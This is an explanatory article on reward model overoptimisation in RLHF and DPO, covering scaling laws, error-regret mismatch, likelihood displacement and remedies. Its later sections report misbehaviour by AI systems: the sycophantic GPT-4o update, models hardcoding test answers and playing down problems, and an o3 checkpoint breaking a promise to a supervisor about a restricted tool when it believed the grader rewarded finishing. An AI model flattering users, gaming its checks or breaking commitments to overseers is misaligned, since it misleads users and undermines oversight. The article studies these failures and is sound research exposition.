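A reward model can become less accurate during training because the policy trained on its scores keeps producing different responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training reinforces both, so the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Some reward model errors do more harm than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned score that is the true quality plus random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, responses that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. Training then improves quality less than it raises the score, but more training still helps. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change outside the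 training data. If the reward model has learned to favour length, for example, the policy keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

### Why low test error is not enough

Developers can test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask how much a good test result guarantees about the policy. They measure the policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error but whose optimal policy has high regret.

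A small example shows how this can happen. A user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and there are three kinds of response:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in an ordinary style | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer in a rare style | 0.001 | 0 | 10 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, and its average error is $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$. The rare style would appear in about two pairs in a test set of 1,000. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer in the rare style, so its regret is 1. In Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, the rare style replaces every space in the harmful answer with a cat emoji.

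A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the three probabilities by $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^{10}$ and rescales them. It gives the previously rare harmful answer 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, so the true reward falls from 0.90 under the reference policy to 0.10.

The error also doesn't have to be as large as 10. For the rare answer to become as likely as a refusal, its score has to exceed the refusal's by $\beta \log(0.9/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 1.68 is enough when $p$ is one in a thousand, and 2.37 is enough when $p$ is one in a million. The average error is about 0.0017 in the first case and 0.0000024 in the second. As a bad response gets rarer, the error therefore becomes much harder to detect in testing, while the KL penalty on the response grows only slowly.

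Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of these results. On the positive side, if the training data gives every response some probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. For a single prompt and no KL penalty, regret stays below $L$ if the average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is below

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \times \text{the probability of the rarest response}$$

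In the example, keeping regret below 0.5 would require an average error below about 0.00035. A language model can write so many different responses that the rarest have almost no probability, and no realistic amount of training would make the average error small enough.

For any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to a bad policy. This can happen if a bad policy's responses are rare enough in the data. Sometimes no choice of data is safe. If the permitted error is 0.01 and there are 100 harmful styles with no overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, which is rare enough, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%. In RLHF with a KL penalty, low error can still lead to a bad policy if every prompt has at least one bad response to which the reference policy gives a low enough probability.

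These are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model that fits it well leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model. The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum, whereas PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and it may never sample a one-in-a-million response. Fluri describes the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks. The results show that a low test error can't rule out a bad policy, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

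### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of labels, since every version of the policy needs fresh judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

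They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold scores well:

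$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $b$ reflects how strongly overoptimisation then lowers the score. Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

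Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score is highest at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20, and beyond a divergence of 148 the policy is worse than before training. Reducing $b$ by an eighth, to 0.35, raises the peak to 2.2 and moves it to a divergence of 41. A modest improvement in the reward model can thus allow much more training before quality starts to fall.

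Larger reward models did help in this way. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

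Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger one did not overoptimise more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about scale, although it rests on only two policy sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

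Using a gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it leaves out some of the difficulty of learning from people. The gold model's scores are consistent and free of the mistakes that tired or hurried people make when an answer misleads them. The proxies also use the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, so they may have learned to predict its scores more easily than they would have learned to predict people's.

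### How much data for how much optimisation?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

When the divergence $K$ from the reference policy is small, the gain grows with the square root of $K$, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the data allows no further gain, and moving further from the reference policy only risks overoptimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with $\log M$. Returns on data diminish quickly, because raising the ceiling on the gain by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons,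 for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

Aouad and colleagues' theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so a comparison gives no information about other responses. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so the experiments matter more than the proof. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 varied prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results and held when they added noise to the labels. They optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting the reference policy's responses, so the formula still needs to be tested with PPO or GRPO.

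The problem also affects methods without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to preference-based methods.

### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped no more than stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged and raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep the policy near the point where the gold score peaks, but developers still need an independent measure of quality to find that point.

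Another option is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. In the bomb example, three reward models might give the rare harmful answer scores of 10, 0 and −1. Using the lowest score would remove any incentive to give that answer. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers as evidence that ensembles and similarly cautious scoring can reduce overoptimisation. This protection depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If all three learned from the same comparisons, in which longer answers always won, they will probably all overrate length.

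Fresh labels deal with the cause more directly. Developers pause training, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, fit a new reward model and continue. The Pong agents of Christiano and colleagues, which sometimes learned to rally endlessly when all the labels came from the start of training, show what can go wrong without this. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold score rises by

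$$b\, d \log k$$

With the illustrative values above ($b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.48$), using four reward models in turn would add about 2.5 to a gold score of 1.8. This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around its own starting policy as the first one was, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the steps become very short. Refreshing the reward model doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise, and each round needs new labels.

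### Accuracy on a benchmark

Developers often choose between reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two fixed responses the higher score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether higher accuracy on such a benchmark leads to a better policy. They trained four reward models and used each in PPO on the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2. They trained two of the reward models only on UltraFeedback and the other two on a mix that added five more datasets, including one on mathematical reasoning.

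| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-$n$ sampling | Policy's average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, broader mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, broader mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The broader mix raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, yet the policy trained with that reward model did slightly worse. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the policy with the lowest average. Best-of-$n$ sampling was a somewhat better guide, since it at least identified the reward model that produced the best policy. This makes sense because it tests how well the reward model picks the best of many responses from the model that PPO will train.

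The policies' averages differ by only 1.2 points, so their exact order may be due to chance. It is clearer that a large gain in the reward model's benchmark accuracy did not visibly improve the policy, possibly because PPO used only prompts from UltraFeedback, where the extra datasets may have been of little use. Better reward models did help on some tasks. With UltraFeedback data, increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on school maths problems from 53% to 58%.

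### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on 25 April, and by 27 April staff could see that the behaviour was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. They began to restore the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

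OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful on its own, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

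The update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both depended on what people liked in the moment. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

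The case is only partly one of misgeneralisation. The ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked, in which case OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as a measure of good advice and give it too much weight. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and never published an experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes. Still, the case shows that a familiar flaw in a reward can get past a large company's tests, and the damage showed up only after release.

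### Replacing the reward model with a check

Developers can avoid the problem when a task allows a verifiable reward, because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Most of the rewards used to train Olmo 3 came from such checks, which may be why its developers could remove the KL penalty without causing overoptimisation.

However, a program can pass a check without doing the task. If the unit tests for a squaring function try only the inputs 2 and 3, a program that just stores the answers 4 and 9 passes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this kind of hardcoding among the things that current models routinely do to score well, along with training on test data and playing down problems in their work. Hardcoding exploits a flaw in the reward as written, not in how a learned reward generalised. More varied tests and hidden test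 cases make cheating harder, but someone has to anticipate the shortcuts.

Training on flawed checks can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated often on graded tasks. In ordinary conversation it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue", but it could be brought to do such things when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

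### Models that learn what the grader wants

A policy can learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, instead of learning the behaviour the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is a different problem from an error in the reward, because the grader, which can be a reward model, a program or a person, may score correctly throughout training. If it does, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one give the same answers and earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent, or when the reward-seeking model has mistaken beliefs about the grader.

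A model can also exploit a reward without being a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about how it will be scored.

To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders:

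1. They wrote a large set of artificial documents, such as news articles and papers, which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A matching set implied the reverse.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did. The more the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

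They put the beliefs in by training because a capable model might recognise a statement about the grader in its prompt as a test.

The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations with harmless differences in style, such as the type of quotation marks. There was little change over the run when the documents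 set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, so the model had not just become generally more obedient.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The open model gpt-oss-120b originally shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points. After other researchers trained it to exploit its rewards, it shifted by 86 points.

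It's less clear how general the trend is. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they differ from the released model, and the strength of the effect varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always.

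Several researchers are trying to explain when this happens, using an idea from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur together with success, whether or not it causes the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait correlated with quality also spread, and a trait correlated with poor quality declined. By the same logic, if reasoning about the grader occurs in 60% of successful attempts and 40% of failures, training will make such reasoning more common even though nobody rewards it.

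Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns this idea into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, whereas a trick for passing one set of tests helps only on those tests. In an earlier toy model, described in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training similarly led reward-seeking to dominate, even when it was very rare at the start.

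Varied training data is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson. It would have worked for the model that learned to pick option A regardless of the question, but a reward-seeker that judges its grader correctly loses no reward when the data becomes more varied. A more accurate reward model wouldn't remove reward-seeking either, and penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what gets penalised. Højmark and colleagues mention one partial remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the shortcut so that taking it no longer goes against instructions. They also recommend testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training, since a finished model may do well on alignment tests only because it has recognised what they reward.

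## Does removing the reward model solve that problem?

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still learns an implicit reward from the same comparisons that a reward model would use, and that reward can also be wrong about responses nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, left open how it would behave on unfamiliar data, and asked whether a slight fall in performance in one of their own experiments was already overoptimisation.

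### One comparison and an unseen response

Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. The training data is a single comparison, in which someone preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

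The probability of $y_3$ doesn't appear in it. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is above zero, so it can't distinguish the last two policies here:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally good by the loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

RLHF can't produce the last policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach with a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore also produce a policy that exploits a reward model's mistakes.

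The second half of the theorem depends on the reference policy giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so it gives every response some too. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally. The comparison contains no information about $y_3$, so a reward model can overrate it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score 0.84 above that of $y_1$ is enough for RLHF to end at the same 0.1 and 0.9. One comparison therefore leaves $y_3$ undetermined under both methods, and the example doesn't show that DPO is more likely to favour it.

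### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make a more careful argument, based on how well the reference policy covers the responses a trained policy might give. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If a policy gives some response half the time and the reference policy gives it once in a thousand, the ratio for that response is 500. $C_{\text{global}}$ is the largest ratio for any policy, and $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

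Suppose each method's learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. Ignoring constants, each method then falls short of the best possible value by at most

$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

RLHF has the smaller factor because its KL divergence is bounded. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can raise the average score by more than $2R$. The KL penalty at the optimum can't exceed the gain in score, so the divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, which is 20 for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so this limit doesn't apply to its divergence. For example, a 100-token answer might have a probability of $e^{-200}$ under the reference policy, and a policy that always gave that answer would have a divergence of 200.

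A small error in the implicit rewards can lead to a large KL penalty. Suppose two compared responses both have a true reward of zero and a reference probability of almost one half, and a third response has a reference probability of $e^{-200}$. Let $\beta = 0.1$. If the implicit rewards of the first two are both 0.01 too low, the policy gives each of them $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times as often as it should. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response. The DPO loss doesn't change, because the difference between the first two implicit rewards is still correct, but the KL penalty on this policy would be about 1.9. Song and colleagues' proof uses a reference probability of exactly zero, which makes the penalty infinite, but the failure doesn't require a probability of zero.

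RLHF's guarantee also has weaknesses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would defeat RLHF too if the reward model could give unlimited scores, but they rule this out because developers normally clip or normalise rewards. They also note that $C_{\text{local}}$ can be very large. In the bomb example, the probability of the rare harmful answer rose from 0.1% to 90%, a ratio of about 900, at a divergence of only 5.9.

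When the policy starts to favour an unseen response under RLHF, it generates that response during training, so the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO computes probabilities only for the responses in its dataset, so its loss does not directly penalise an unseen one.

Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible responses to each, and small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. The comparisons covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO still learned the best policy, which they attribute to the KL penalty. The test shows that the failure can happen in ordinary training, not only in a constructed optimum. The result is weak evidence about language models because PPO could easily try all eight responses, and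 a response with a reference probability of 0.11 isn't rare.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measures how direct methods behave as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and their co-authors trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss stops falling once the gap between the two answers is wide enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, giving different amounts of KL divergence, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

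With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

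With a weak constraint on divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse over the rest of a single pass. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, with little or no decline at the largest size.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate, so they didn't help to find the best stopping point. Penalising length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, although the smaller models' implicit rewards followed length especially closely.

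The study attributes these results to how little the comparisons constrain the trained policy. Suppose one person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference policy gives the two equal probability, the DPO loss only requires that the trained policy does so too. The trained policy can therefore give $y_1$, $y_2$ and everything else probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. In a toy task with a single comparison between two paths through a tree, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

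Quality falls for a different reason in DPO than in RLHF. A long RLHF run in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes. DPO has the advantage of having no separate reward model to exploit, and it makes unseen responses more likely only as a side effect of how the network generalises from the stored pairs. But this can lower quality within one pass through the data, so a long DPO run isn't safe just because it lacks a reward model.

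### How well implicit rewards generalise

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. The experiments used three models and three training datasets, and tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The two were about equal on held-out pairs from their own dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of cases. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of cases, though the gap was fairly small. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

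Razin and colleagues offer an explanation. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, which tends to encode meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the individual tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to 1, so making "agree" more likely can make "concur" less likely, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer.

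The researchers tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit rewards were consistently ranking the reworded answers the wrong way round.

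The results on realistic data, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, are less one-sided:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
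| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards did much better with new wording, but implicit rewards did ten points better when models trained on chat judged maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why. An explicit reward model is therefore not always the safer choice for unfamiliar data.

They also tested the rival explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because producing answers is harder than judging them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though its network could not produce any correct routes. So a model can judge answers without being able to produce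 them. The test measured only the accuracy of rewards, so Swamy and colleagues' explanation could still be right about why the trained policies differ.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, not on how large either probability is. Suppose training takes the preferred answer from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 10, so the loss falls, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely and 19% of the probability has moved to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

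The probability of the preferred answer can fall even when training uses one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The explanation lies in how the model scores words. Each word has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Take invented vectors with two components, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). One step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

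- "No": $-2 + 1 = -1$
- "Never": $-3 + 0 = -3$
- "Yes": $2 + 1 = 3$

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more. The negative meaning shared by the two training words has cancelled out, leaving a direction that points towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the word vectors, which favours "No", so displacement doesn't always occur.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and the rejected answer. The score, which they call CHES, is

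$$H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

and it is higher when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. The higher the scores, the more probability the preferred answers lost, while in the groups with low scores the preferred answers became more likely. Counting how many characters differ between the answers didn't predict displacement.

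In the most worrying result, DPO was meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests but made them refuse fewer. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on new requests. Each model had written two answers to each request, and refusals were labelled as preferred over other answers. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model was used to choose between them. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Unfamiliar training data doesn't explain it either, because the models wrote the answers themselves.

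### Displacement can also be harmless

If the best answer isn't in the data, both compared answers should become less likely. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that start with equal probability, where the model's features for the second are halfway between those for the first and the third. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and people compare only the first two. With $\beta = 1$, DPO moves the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred second response loses probability to the third, which is better. The result is good because the features happen to reflect the true reward. With different features, the same step could make a bad response more likely.

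A moderate fall in the probability of the preferred answers is also normal in practice. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those answers first, so almost any move away from that policy makes them less likely on average. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates improved at first while the preferred answers became less likely, then declined as their probability kept falling.

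Finding out where the probability goes is harder. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers gradually fell during DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, probability became concentrated on outputs to which the model already gave high probability. That would be harmless if the model's most likely answers were good, but not if the model tended to comply with dangerous requests.

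### Remedies

Refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Adding a loss term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Using a different dataset, with human labels and answers from a varied set of models, prevented the drop too.

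Filtering throws away most of the data, and some researchers think this is wasteful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and schedules training by difficulty. Its method, MixDPO, beat both the added likelihood term and DPOP, another loss designed to prevent displacement, on Llama 3 8B. The comparison measured general chat quality, so it doesn't show whether MixDPO would have preserved refusals.

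Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, addresses the missing penalty on unseen responses. It keeps the DPO loss on stored comparisons but also samples fresh responses from the policy and applies a KL penalty to them. The fresh responses need no labels and no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, it improved both quality and divergence:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
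|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO in a similar set-up, and it loses part of DPO's saving in computation because it generates text during training. On Llama 3 8B, HyPO mostly prevented the drop in performance that DPO caused. The model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

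Other proposals stay fully offline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another measure of distance. The resulting method, SquaredPO, performs about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, with less displacement and more resistance to overoptimisation. The paper proves that its condition on the distance measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble to make DPO more cautious, much as developers do with reward models. None of these has become a standard fix. *Suan* (2026), a September paper on safety training, still describes displacement as a problem for most direct methods.

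### Shared and separate risks

Some failures that look like DPO's own also affect RLHF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the worse answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, the true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. By the paper's own formula, RLHF's optimal policy improves the ratio by a factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, so the worse answer is still about 14 times as likely. DPO's loss is lowest at the same ratio if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two methods then share an optimum, although Yang and colleagues argue that they have different objectives in such cases. The problem is a poor reference policy combined with a strong penalty for departing from it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 makes the better answer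 the more likely one under both methods. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint that keeps the preferred answer more likely.

RLHF and DPO also both learn any biases in the comparisons and have to generalise to responses outside the data. In RLHF, training can then push the policy towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In DPO, the generalisation changes the policy directly, with no check on what it now writes, and training can make even the preferred responses less likely.

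Iterative DPO has some of both risks, because something has to label the new responses in each round. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared labelling by an explicit reward model with labelling by DPO's own implicit reward, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, adjusted for length. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. In such a short run, the explicit model's better accuracy on new responses mattered more than the risk that the policy would exploit it.

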